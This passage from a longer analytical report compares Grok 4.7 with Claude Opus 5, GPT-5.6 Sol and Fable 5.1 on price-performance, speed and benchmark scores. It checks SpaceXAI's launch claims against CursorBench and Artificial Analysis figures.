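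Cursor also sells its own coding model, Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding tests, but beat both on CursorBench when all models used default settings. CursorBench may be biased toward models that Cursor trained on similar work, or Composer may simply suit Cursor's software. The newer CursorBench 4.0 does not appear to favor Composer 2.5, which scores 27.7 percent on it.

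The cost figures still have some value. Outsiders can't run the private tasks, but they can check whether the costs are plausible, and Cursor publishes results for every effort level, including some that are unflattering to Grok.

### Score against cost on CursorBench 4.0

From its launch chart, SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.7 is "at the frontier in price-performance". A model is at this frontier if no other model on the chart scores at least as well for less money. Cursor gives the numbers for each effort setting:

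| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (low) | 33.1% | $1.58 | 15,677 | 40 |
| Grok 4.7 (medium) | 41.6% | $3.49 | 36,683 | 60 |
| Grok 4.7 (high) | 43.9% | $4.69 | 56,382 | 71 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 46.3% | $6.01 | 70,141 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 40.7% | $4.87 | 31,995 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 (medium) | 43.3% | $6.94 | 45,272 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 44.7% | $9.00 | 61,405 | 86 |
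| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 46.1% | $11.43 | 80,094 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 46.6% | $11.95 | 85,384 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 24.6% | $0.87 | 4,885 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 31.1% | $1.77 | 10,111 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 35.7% | $2.85 | 16,174 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 37.7% | $4.40 | 24,729 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 41.7% | $8.23 | 42,944 | 99 |

These results support SpaceXAI's claim about Opus 5. Grok at xhigh scores within half a point of Opus 5 at max and costs half as much. For every other Opus 5 setting, some Grok setting scores higher and costs less. Customers who don't need the highest scores save less. Grok at high costs 68 percent as much as Opus 5 at medium, and Grok at medium costs 72 percent as much as Opus 5 at low. Grok scores slightly higher in both cases.

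Grok does even better against Sol at max effort, since Grok at medium effort gets practically the same score for 42 percent of the cost. But Sol is competitive when a customer wants to spend little. At high effort, Sol scores 35.7 percent for $2.85, and Grok needs its $3.49 medium setting to match that. Sol at low effort costs less than any Grok setting, but its score is much lower.

Claude Fable 5.1 is also at the frontier. At medium effort it scores 46.8 percent for $7.05, about the same score as Grok at xhigh for only 17 percent more. Fable's output tokens cost $50 per million, more than eight times as much as Grok's, but it makes up most of the difference by using fewer tokens. It writes 45,411 tokens in 63 steps, while Grok writes 70,141 in 88.

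Cursor's token counts appear to cover only output, because Grok's 70,141 tokens would cost $0.84 even at the doubled output rate for long prompts, while its average bill was $6.01. At standard rates, output accounts for about 7 percent of Grok's bill at xhigh, 10 percent of Sol's at max and 18 percent of Opus 5's at max. Almost all of the rest is input, and much of that is probably history that the agent rereads.

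Grok at xhigh cost $5.94 less than Opus 5 at max, and output accounts for only $1.71 of that difference. Opus 5's prices are higher for fresh input and for storing it, but the same as Grok's for rereading it. Opus 5 also took 106 steps to Grok's 88, so it probably reread more. A customer whose tasks took Grok more steps than Opus 5 would save less than in this test.

### Longer runs on CursorBench 4.1

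Cursor later changed some of the problems and gave agents more time. On the resulting version, 4.1, Cursor lists Grok 4.7 at xhigh as scoring 48.6 percent for $10.19 per task, and Sol at max as scoring 40.9 percent for $7.60. Grok costs 34 percent more than Sol at these settings, whereas on version 4.0 it cost 27 percent less.

The longer time limit is a plausible reason. Grok's average rose from 88 steps to 110, while Sol's rose only from 99 to 100. The old limit may have cut off Grok's longest and most expensive runs. The changed problems could also have contributed.

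Grok still offers more for the money than Sol at the top of Sol's range. At medium effort, it scores 42.5 percent on version 4.1 for $5.52, which is 1.6 points more than Sol at max for 27 percent less. The saving was larger on version 4.0, at 58 percent for a nearly equal score. At lower scores, the advantage mostly disappears. Sol at xhigh scores 37.4 percent for $4.32, and Grok would cost about $4.23 for the same score, based on linear interpolation between its low and medium settings.

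The two versions also give opposite results on whether Grok 4.7 costs more than Grok 4.6. On version 4.0, Grok 4.7 at high effort cost 10 percent less than Grok 4.6 at the same setting, although it wrote 36 percent more and took 71 steps instead of 48. On version 4.1, it cost 61 percent more, $6.88 against $4.28. The version 4.1 result is more consistent with the increases that Artificial Analysis measured. Version 4.0, which SpaceXAI used in its launch chart, is the only one of these tests on which Grok 4.7 cost less than Grok 4.6 at equal effort.

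### What higher effort buys

On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, raising Grok 4.7 from high to xhigh adds $1.59, or 26 percent, to the average cost of a task and leaves the rounded score at 35. Rounding could hide an improvement of less than one point. Going from low to high adds four points and more than doubles the cost, from $2.92 to $6.18.

Coding work benefits more from the highest setting. On CursorBench 4.0, raising Grok from high to xhigh adds 2.4 points to its score and $1.32 to the cost of each task. The table below shows the extra cost per point gained for each step up in setting.

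| Step up in effort | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | $0.22 per point | $0.80 per point | $0.14 per point |
| Medium to high | $0.52 per point | $1.47 per point | $0.23 per point |
| High to xhigh | $0.55 per point | $1.74 per point | $0.78 per point |
| Xhigh to max | no max setting | $1.04 per point | $0.96 per point |

Each additional point costs more as the effort setting rises, except at Opus 5's last step, where the gain is only half a point and could easily be noise. Sol's improvements are the cheapest up to the high setting, but it starts from a much lower score. Opus 5 already scores 40.7 percent at the low setting, so it has less to gain, and each additional point is expensive.

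The same setting can produce very different amounts of thinking in different models. At high, Grok writes about 56,000 tokens per CursorBench task, Opus 5 about 61,000 and Sol only 16,000. Sol is 39 percent cheaper than Grok at that setting, but it also scores 8.2 points lower. It makes more sense to compare the cheapest setting of each model that reaches a required score.

SpaceXAI advertised that Grok 4.7 scored 5.9 points higher than Grok 4.6 on CursorBench 4.0, but the two models ran at different effort settings. Grok 4.6 scores one point higher at xhigh than at high, so the gain at equal effort is still 4.9 points.

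Whether low effort is good value depends on the work. On the Intelligence Index, it cuts Grok 4.7's cost by 53 percent compared with high and lowers the score from 35 to 31. On CursorBench 4.0, it saves 66 percent, but the score falls by about a quarter, from 43.9 to 33.1 percent. That is also far below Grok 4.6's 41.4 percent at xhigh, although the two tie on the Index. A company that switched its coding agents to low effort because of the Index result would probably be disappointed. Medium would be a safer way to save, since it costs 26 percent less than high and loses only 2.3 points.

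## How fast Grok 4.7 is

Grok 4.7 probably writes at about the same speed as Claude Opus 5 and more slowly than GPT-5.6 Sol. At equal effort, it takes several times as long as either to begin its answer. At comparable settings, it isn't twice as fast as either model on any measure that Artificial Analysis published in late 2026. The fast variant, which costs double, probably does write twice as fast as standard Opus 5.

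### Three measures of speed

- **Output speed** is the number of tokens a model writes per second.
- **Time to first answer token** is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. It includes the time a reasoning model spends thinking.
- **Time per task** is the average number of minutes a model needs to complete one task in a test suite.

The first and last are linked by a simple formula:

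time per task ≈ output tokens per task ÷ output speed

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 36,000 output tokens per task and 59 tokens per second for Grok 4.6 at high effort on 22 September. Dividing the tokens by the speed gives 610 seconds, close to the listed time of 607 seconds, or about 10 minutes. A model that wrote twice as much at the same speed would take about 20 minutes.

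Three later Artificial Analysis readings for Grok 4.6 at xhigh show the same relationship: 12.5 minutes per task at 78 tokens per second, 12.8 minutes at 76, and 13.9 minutes at 70. Each works out to about 58,400 tokens per task, so the time changed only because the speed did.

Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task instead of measuring it, so the figure leaves out the time an agent's tools take to run. A coding agent that waits ten minutes for a program to finish takes ten minutes longer than the calculated time, whichever model it uses.

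Artificial Analysis also changed its definitions during the autumn. At the end of October, its *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* still excluded the wait for the first token from the time per task. Artificial Analysis now calculates time per task from an output speed that includes this wait, dividing output tokens by the total request time. September and November readings therefore measure slightly different things, so comparing models within one period is safer.

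### Output speed

The table gives output speeds in tokens per second. Sol has two values in some rows because Artificial Analysis listed different readings in two comparisons from 22 September.

| Effort | Grok 4.6, 22 Sept | Grok 4.6, early Dec | Opus 5, 22 Sept | Opus 5, 23 Nov | Sol, 22 Sept | Sol, 30 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 | 67 | 54 | 72 | 58 | 106 |
| Medium | 54 | 75 | 57 | 77 | 58 and 59 | 112 |
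| High | 59 | 69 | 56 | 76 | 55 and 64 | 113 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 70 | 53 | 78 | 60 and 69 | 122 |
| Max | no max setting | no max setting | 54 | 77 | 65 and 73 | 113 |

Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 were about equally fast in both periods. Sol was slightly faster than both in September and about 50 percent faster by the end of November. Effort makes little difference to how quickly a model writes.

Grok 4.7 is missing from the table. SpaceXAI gave no speed figure at launch, and Franzen noted at the time that there were no independent measurements yet. Artificial Analysis' November tables for SpaceXAI's models list Grok 4.7's times but not its output speed.

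Grok 4.7's speed can still be estimated. SpaceXAI says it runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6, and the measured times fit this. On 21 November, Artificial Analysis listed 25.0 minutes per task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh, almost exactly twice the 12.4 minutes for Grok 4.6 at the same setting. Digital Matters had reported in September that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many tokens as Grok 4.6. If that ratio still held on the newer version of the Index, the extra tokens explain the whole difference in time, and both models ran at about 78 tokens per second that day.

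The speed estimate depends heavily on the ratio of Grok 4.7's tokens to Grok 4.6's. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 wrote only 36 percent more tokens than Grok 4.6 at high effort. If that ratio held for the Index, Grok 4.7's speed would be about 53 tokens per second. The higher estimate is more plausible because its ratio comes from an earlier version of the same Index.

Even at 78 tokens per second, Grok 4.7 is far too slow to support SpaceXAI's slogan. In November, it would have needed 154 tokens per second to be twice as fast as Opus 5 at max, and 226 to be twice as fast as Sol. The September readings were lower, but Grok 4.7 would still have needed more than 105 to double Opus 5's speed.

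An older model, Grok 4.3, did reach that level. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists it at 110 tokens per second at medium effort, about double Opus 5's September speed. But Grok 4.3 was much weaker, scoring 38 on a version of the Index where Sol scored 61.

### The wait for an answer

The time to first answer token matters most in a conversation, where someone is waiting for the reply. The next table gives it in seconds. The readings are from 21 and 22 November for Grok 4.7, 23 November for Opus 5 and 30 November for Sol.

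| Effort | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.6 and 10.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Medium | not listed | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| High | 41.7 and 37.5 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Xhigh | 62.9 and 60.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Max | no max setting | 22.9 | 46.0 |

Grok 4.7 takes three to five times as long to start answering as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at every setting they share. Grok at xhigh also takes longer to start than either of the others at max. This is probably because Grok generates more thinking tokens first, since a model that writes 78 tokens per second can produce about 4,900 tokens in 63 seconds.

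Grok 4.7 is also much slower than Grok 4.6 on this measure. On 21 November, Grok 4.6 began its answer after 15.8 seconds at high and 29.0 seconds at xhigh, less than half of Grok 4.7's wait at either setting. SpaceXAI's statement that the two models are equally fast can therefore be true only of output speed.

The best evidence for "twice as fast" comes from Grok 4.6 in September. It started answering after 40.6 seconds at high effort and 33.1 seconds at xhigh, while Sol at max took 99.4 seconds in the same comparison and Opus 5 at max took 62.6. Grok was 2.4 to 3 times as fast as Sol, but less than twice as fast as Opus 5. Its lead over Sol depended on running Sol at max. At high effort, Sol started after 9.7 seconds and scored only two points lower than Grok 4.6 on the Index.

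For short answers, most of the total time is the wait before the first visible word. In September, Grok 4.6 at high took 49.0 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, and 83 percent of that time passed before the first visible word.

### Time per task

Time per task is the most useful of the three measures for companies that let agents work on their own. The figures below are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

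| Model and effort | Date of reading | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (low) | 21 and 22 Nov | 10.3 and 10.2 | 31 |
| Grok 4.7 (high) | 21 and 22 Nov | 20.5 and 20.1 | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 21 and 22 Nov | 25.0 and 24.3 | 35 |
| Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | 21 Nov and early Dec | 12.4 and 13.9 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 23 Nov | 25.5 | 44 |

At xhigh, Grok 4.7 takes 2 to 5 percent less time than Opus 5 at max. At high, its default setting, it takes about 20 percent less. It is more than twice as fast only at low, where it scores 13 points lower than Opus 5.

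Customers can also turn down the effort on Opus 5. On 22 September, Opus 5 took 171 seconds per task at low effort and 818 seconds at max. If the ratio were the same on version 5, Opus 5 at low would take a little over five minutes per task, about half as long as Grok 4.7 at low.

Artificial Analysis hasn't published a time per task for Sol on version 5, but Sol was faster than Grok 4.6 on the September versions. Sol at max took 399 seconds per task in one comparison and 450 in the other, while Grok 4.6 at high took 607. With twice Grok 4.6's output at the same speed, Grok 4.7 would have taken about 20 minutes, roughly three times as long as Sol.

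In the September figures, Sol and Opus 5 reached about the same score as Grok 4.6 in about half the time. Grok 4.6 at high scored 44 in 10.1 minutes. Sol at xhigh scored 44 in 4.8 or 5.5 minutes, depending on the comparison, and Opus 5 at medium scored 45 in 5.2 minutes.

The September times for Opus 5 don't fit the formula. At max effort, 73,000 tokens at 54 tokens per second should take 1,352 seconds, but Artificial Analysis lists 818. At every effort setting, the listed time is about 40 percent shorter than the formula predicts. Artificial Analysis may have measured speed in a standard token that holds more text than Opus 5's own tokens. To explain the gap, a standard token would have to equal about 1.65 Opus tokens, which is close to the ratio of 1.73 that OpenRouter found between Anthropic's tokenizer and its own for very long prompts. The time and the speed could also come from different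 providers. If the formula's result is right, Opus 5 at medium effort needed 8.5 minutes, which is still less than Grok 4.6 needed.

Results are similar for coding tasks. Dividing the CursorBench 4.0 token counts by the late-2026 speeds gives writing times of about 15 minutes for Grok 4.7 at xhigh, 18 for Opus 5 at max and 6 for Sol at max. If Opus 5's speed is measured in larger standard tokens, its estimate falls to about 11 minutes. Grok at medium, which matches Sol's top score, would need about 8 minutes.

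Grok 4.6 took fewer turns than Opus 5 on long office projects, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). This gave it one clear advantage, since fewer turns mean fewer waits for tools and network connections, which the time per task doesn't include. Grok 4.7 seems to have lost some of this advantage, because it took more steps than Grok 4.6 on CursorBench 4.0.

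Failed requests can also cause delays. On 21 November, Artificial Analysis recorded a failure rate of 1.5 percent for Grok 4.7 at xhigh, and 0.0 percent for every older SpaceXAI model it listed. If failures were independent, an agent that sent 88 requests would have about a 74 percent chance of at least one failure. The agent can usually resend a failed request, so the delay should be small.

### Why faster service costs more

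A provider can make a model faster by serving fewer customers at once on the same chips. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters (billions of numbers set during training) from memory. Reading them takes the same time for one customer as for a hundred, so providers group requests into a batch and compute the next token for all of them in a single pass.

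Each additional customer makes the pass slightly longer. If a pass takes *a* milliseconds plus *b* milliseconds for each of *n* customers, then:

- each customer receives 1000 / (*a* + *bn*) tokens per second
- the chip time needed for each token is *a*/*n* + *b* milliseconds

A larger batch spreads the fixed time *a* over more customers, which makes tokens cheaper but slows everyone down. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.1, values chosen only for illustration:

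| Customers in the batch | Length of a pass | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 ms | 71 | 7,143 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 7 ms | 143 | 4,286 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.1 ms | 244 | 244 | 29 |

Cutting the batch from 100 customers to 30 doubles the speed and raises the cost per token by two thirds. A provider that charged double for this would earn more per token. But further speed gains quickly become very expensive, and in this example no customer could get more than 250 tokens per second.

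Better software can raise speed without this trade-off. OpenAI describes several methods it used for GPT-5.6, including load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a process that takes less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. When the draft is good, the model produces several tokens in the time it would take to produce one.

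Different hardware can also shorten the fixed part of each pass. Cerebras, which works with OpenAI, builds very large chips with fast on-chip memory that greatly reduces the time needed to read the parameters.

### Why the readings change

Batching also explains why speed depends on demand. When more customers use a model, the provider can put more requests in each batch or hold them in a queue, and both slow the service down. Artificial Analysis lists infrastructure changes, load balancing and updates as other reasons a provider's performance changes over time.

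Measurements can vary a lot even over short periods. Between 21 and 22 November, Grok 4.7's wait at low effort fell from 13.6 to 10.5 seconds, or 23 percent, while its time per task barely changed. On 22 September, the two comparisons listed speeds of 73 and 65 tokens per second for Sol at max effort, and waits of 130 and 99 seconds. So a difference of 10 or 20 percent between two models means little if it comes from a single reading, but a twofold difference should be easy to see.

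All three models with output speed readings became faster over the autumn. From September to the last readings, output speed rose 27 percent for Grok 4.6 at xhigh, 43 percent for Opus 5 at max, and at least 55 percent for Sol at max. Sol's wait also fell, from about 100 seconds or more to 92 seconds at the end of October and 46 seconds at the end of November.

Artificial Analysis' new definitions may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that all three makers had released newer models, so many customers had probably moved off the older ones, leaving more capacity for those who stayed. If so, the November readings are somewhat unfair to Grok 4.7, which was still SpaceXAI's newest model in those tables, while Opus 5 and Sol had been replaced. The September readings avoid this problem, but they cover Grok 4.6 instead of 4.7, and they don't show a twofold lead in output speed or time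 per task either.

### What the fast modes cost

All three companies offer a faster version of their model. In the table below, the speed for Sol's faster version is OpenAI's own figure. The others are estimates that multiply each model's standard speed in late 2026 by the speedup its maker states.

| | Grok 4.7 fast variant | Claude Opus 5 fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to standard | 2 times | about 2.5 times | up to 14 times |
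| Tokens per second | about 156 | about 190 | up to 750 |
| Price relative to standard | 2 times | 2 times | not announced at launch |
| Output price per million tokens | $12 | $50 | not announced at launch |
| Extra output price for each extra token per second | about $0.08 | about $0.22 | unknown |
| Availability | Cursor and Grok Build | Anthropic's API (research preview) and Cursor | selected API customers |

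Paying twice the standard price raises Opus 5's speed by 150 percent, compared with 100 percent for Grok 4.7. But Opus 5's standard price is much higher, so each extra token per second costs nearly three times as much as with Grok.

The difference is smaller for a finished task. If the fast variant halves the time and doubles the bill, Grok 4.7 at xhigh would go from 25.0 minutes and $7.77 to 12.5 minutes and $15.54 on version 5 of the Index, or about 62 cents per minute saved. Opus 5 at max would go from 25.5 minutes and $11.82 to 10.2 minutes and $23.64 with its fast mode, or about 77 cents per minute saved. Grok's actual cost per minute saved should be slightly lower, because SpaceXAI adds only 50 percent to the price of long prompts in the fast variant.

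The fast variant of Grok would thus finish a task in about half the time standard Opus 5 needs, which matches the slogan, but it would cost about 31 percent more instead of half as much. At high effort, the fast variant would take about 10 minutes and cost $12.36, only 5 percent more than Opus 5 at max. In both cases, Grok scores nine points lower.

Lowering the effort saves time and money. Switching standard Grok 4.7 from xhigh to high saves 4.5 minutes per task, and switching from xhigh to low saves nearly 15. The fast variant makes more sense for customers who need the quality of the higher settings and are paying someone to wait for the result.

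OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the fastest of the three options on 13 August, more than a month before Grok 4.7 came out. Ultrafast runs Sol on Cerebras hardware, and OpenAI suggests it for work such as diagnosing a system failure in progress. The claim that it is "up to 14 times" as fast implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, close to the lowest September readings. Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second would be less than seven times the speed of OpenAI's standard service at the end of November. At the Ultrafast speed, Sol could write the 29,000 tokens of an average Index task from September in about 39 seconds, while Grok 4.7's fast variant would need more than three minutes.

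## How far Grok 4.7 trails or leads in performance

Grok 4.7 is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol overall and clearly weaker than Claude Opus 5. It beats Sol on five of the seven tests that SpaceXAI published at launch, with its largest leads in legal work and electrical engineering. Sol is probably better at hard physics, scientific computing and reading complicated documents. Opus 5 scores nine points higher than Grok 4.7 on the Intelligence Index, but the two are level on Cursor's coding test, CursorBench 4.0.

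### SpaceXAI's launch results

SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.7 with Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All scores are percentages except those for AA-Briefcase, which are Elo ratings.

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Grok's lead over Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks | 46.3 | 41.7 | +4.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0 (high) | 72.7 | −1.7 | 70.0 |
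| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 39.4 | +24.6 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 1,657 | 1,487 | +170 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long jobs on a command line | 38.0 | 37.3 | +0.7 | 57.9 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6 | 2.5 | +17.1 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 60.5 | −3.8 | 62.1 |

Grok also beats Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests, including a one-point lead on DeepSWE.

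Grok leads Sol on one of the two software engineering tests, CursorBench, and trails it slightly on the other, DeepSWE. SpaceXAI notes that Grok's DeepSWE score comes from high effort, one step below its maximum, but doesn't explain why. Going from high to xhigh added 2.4 points to Grok's CursorBench score. A similar gain on DeepSWE would have put Grok just ahead of Sol.

SpaceXAI doesn't describe the tasks in EEBench or how it grades them. Grok 4.6 already scored 53.0 percent, so more than half of Grok 4.7's lead over Sol existed before the new model. Artificial Analysis doesn't list EEBench among its tests, which makes this result hard to check.

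In Terminal-Bench, an agent works on a computer by typing commands, as a programmer would. Grok improved the most on this benchmark, from 20.3 percent with Grok 4.6 to 38.0 percent with Grok 4.7. It is now level with Sol but 20 points behind Fable 5.1.

On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model handles clinical questions, Grok 4.7 scores 8.2 points higher than Grok 4.6 but trails Opus 5 and Sol. OpenAI developed HealthBench, so Sol may have an advantage on it, as Grok may on CursorBench.

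### Legal work and its low scores

The legal test comes from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Artificial Analysis uses a version with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The score is an all-pass rate: a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every requirement in a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and includes no invented material.

An answer that misses one requirement out of many counts as a failure, which explains why even the best score is below 20 percent. Sol's 2.5 percent therefore doesn't mean that the rest of its legal work is useless. SpaceXAI's percentages fit a test of 120 tasks, which would mean 3 passes for Sol, 8 for Fable 5.1, 19 for Grok 4.6 and between 23 and 24 for Grok 4.7. The difference of about 20 tasks between Grok 4.7 and Sol is too large to be chance.

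In *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, Cross (2026) calculates that a customer would need about five runs for each successful legal task, at 81,000 output tokens per run. The output alone would cost about $2.50 for the five runs. But this estimate assumes that every task has the same chance of success on every run. A model may instead pass the same fifth of the tasks each time and fail the rest.

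Cross also correctly criticizes Grok 4.7 for failing most of the long tasks SpaceXAI built it for, but the same is true of its rivals. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5 fails 53 percent of the tasks and Sol 58 percent.

### What a 170-point lead in office work means

AA-Briefcase asks an agent for finished documents such as research reports, presentations and spreadsheets. Grok 4.7's rating of 1,657 is 170 points higher than Sol's 1,487. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of *d* points implies this expected win rate:

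expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For *d* = 170, 10^(−0.425) is about 0.376, and 1 / 1.376 is about 0.73, so Grok 4.7 should produce the better work in about 73 percent of direct comparisons with Sol. The same formula gives it about 65 percent against Grok 4.6 and 47 percent against Fable 5.1.

The 73 percent shows the size of the lead, not the share of comparisons that Grok won. Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Briefcase rating by combining a measure of how many rubric requirements the work meets with separate Elo ratings for the quality of its analysis and its presentation. A model could earn a high overall rating with accurate but ugly documents, or with attractive ones that contain more mistakes.

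Models can rank differently on the three measures. In July, Artificial Analysis found Opus 5 far ahead on analysis but about 40 points behind Sol on presentation. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Grok 4.6 as consistently strong on all three.

### Claude Opus 5's missing scores

Opus 5 appears only in SpaceXAI's CursorBench chart, where it scores almost the same as Grok 4.7. Someone who read only SpaceXAI's announcement could conclude that the two models are equally good.

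The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a different result. The table shows each model's score at or near its highest effort.

| Index version | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August) | 63 | 61 | 61 | not yet released |
| 4.3 (September) | 51 | 47 | 44 | not in this comparison |
| 5 (late 2026) | 44 | no published score | 31 | 35 |

On version 5, Artificial Analysis puts Grok 4.7 nine points behind Opus 5. Grok 4.6 trails by 13, so the new model closed less than a third of the gap.

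Office work probably explains little of the nine-point gap. In July, Opus 5 at max effort had an AA-Briefcase rating of 1,720, 215 points above Sol's at the time. Grok 4.7 leads Sol by 170 points. If Opus 5 kept its lead over Sol on the newer version of the test, it would be about 45 points ahead of Grok 4.7, with an expected win rate of 56 percent. At high effort, Opus 5 led Sol by 101 points, so by the same reasoning Grok 4.7 would rate higher than Opus 5 at that setting.

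A 45-point lead on AA-Briefcase adds only about 0.3 points to the Index. To score nine points higher overall, Opus 5 would need to average about ten points more than Grok across the other eight tests.

Grok 4.7 therefore matches Opus 5 on CursorBench but not in general performance. Grok may be especially good at the kind of coding that Cursor tests, or Opus 5's advantage may be mostly outside coding. Software engineering and command-line work together make up only a quarter of the Index.

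### GPT-5.6 Sol on independent tests

Artificial Analysis has published Sol's results on six of the nine tests, but no overall version 5 score. The next table compares those results with Artificial Analysis' results for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7's scores on AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench are SpaceXAI's own, and Cross reports the AA-Omniscience scores, which measure factual knowledge.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | Grok 4.7 |
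|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects | 1,479 | 1,538 | 1,657 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automated office workflows | 60% | 67% | |
| GDP.pdf | Reading professional documents | 27% | 17% | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 40% | 17% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 22% | 3% | |
| CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 56% | 40% | |
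| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | | 20% | |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult exam-style questions | | 22% | |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | | 46% | 47% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (lower is better) | Factual questions | | 40% | 29% |

Grok 4.6 scored higher than Sol on tests of office projects and workflow automation, but Sol was well ahead on the other four tests for which both have scores. SpaceXAI's launch table includes only one of those four, Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 has caught up with Sol.

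The Index score helps to estimate how Grok 4.7 does on the remaining tests. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* gives the weights of the coding and general knowledge tests. With those weights, the ones Artificial Analysis publishes, and an assumed 5 percent each for workflow automation and document reading, Grok 4.6's results add up to 30.9, which matches its rounded score of 31.

Replacing Grok 4.6's results with the known results for Grok 4.7 changes the total as follows:

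- AA-Briefcase adds 0.9 points.
- Terminal-Bench adds 2.1 points.
- AA-Omniscience adds 0.6 points.

This brings the total to about 34.5. Grok 4.7's published score is 35, so the other six tests together can have added only about one point to the total, which means they improved by less than two points each on average. They could have improved more if Artificial Analysis measured lower scores on the first two tests than SpaceXAI did. Even so, Grok 4.7 probably still trails Sol in physics, scientific computing and document reading, where Grok 4.6 was 10 to 19 points behind.

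A similar calculation gives a rough overall score for Sol. Its six known results contribute about 24.6 points. If Sol did as well as Grok 4.6 on the remaining three tests, it would score about 37, compared with 35 for Grok 4.7. Sol would fall below 35 only if its average on those three tests, weighted by their share of the Index, were under 26 percent. Grok 4.6 averaged 32 percent. Sol could score that low if it often guessed at factual questions, so the safest conclusion is that Sol and Grok 4.7 are about level.

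Grok 4.7 improved on factual questions mostly by declining to answer more often instead of giving wrong answers. Its accuracy is barely higher than Grok 4.6's, but its wrong answers fell from about 21 percent of all questions to 15 percent. For a customer who relies on the answers without checking each one, that drop matters more than the small gain in accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into scores for different professions by giving more weight to the relevant ones. On version 4.3 of the Index, Grok 4.6 at high effort compared with Sol at max as follows:

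| Field | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 54 | 53 |
| Legal | 52 | 50 |
| Finance and accounting | 49 | 49 |
| Healthcare and medical | 45 | 46 |
| Strategy and operations | 53 | 55 |
| Engineering | 45 | 49 |

Grok leads in law and Sol leads in medicine, as in SpaceXAI's launch table, but the gaps are much smaller. In engineering, Sol leads by four points on general tests such as physics problems and command-line work, none of which covers electrical engineering specifically. On EEBench, even Grok 4.6 beats Sol by nearly 14 points. A company that designs circuits might reasonably give EEBench more weight if the test's contents were available.

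### How reliable the comparisons are

Small leads in the launch table may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.1, the successor to the version SpaceXAI used, with three attempts per task for each agent. On a test of that size, a score of 38 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 to 6 points, depending on how consistently a model passes or fails a given task. Grok's 0.7-point lead over Sol equals less than half a task.

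Grok 4.6's results show the same problem. It scored 21 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at high effort and 17 percent at xhigh. The lower score at xhigh is more likely due to random variation than to the extra thinking.

SpaceXAI's figures also differ somewhat from those of Artificial Analysis. The table includes ratings for GDPval, a test based on the work of professionals such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts.

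| Result | SpaceXAI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max), AA-Briefcase | 1,487 | 1,479 |
| Grok 4.6 (high), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 21% |
| Grok 4.6 (high), AA-Briefcase | 1,546 | 1,534 |
| Grok 4.6 (high), GDPval | 1,605 | 1,643 |

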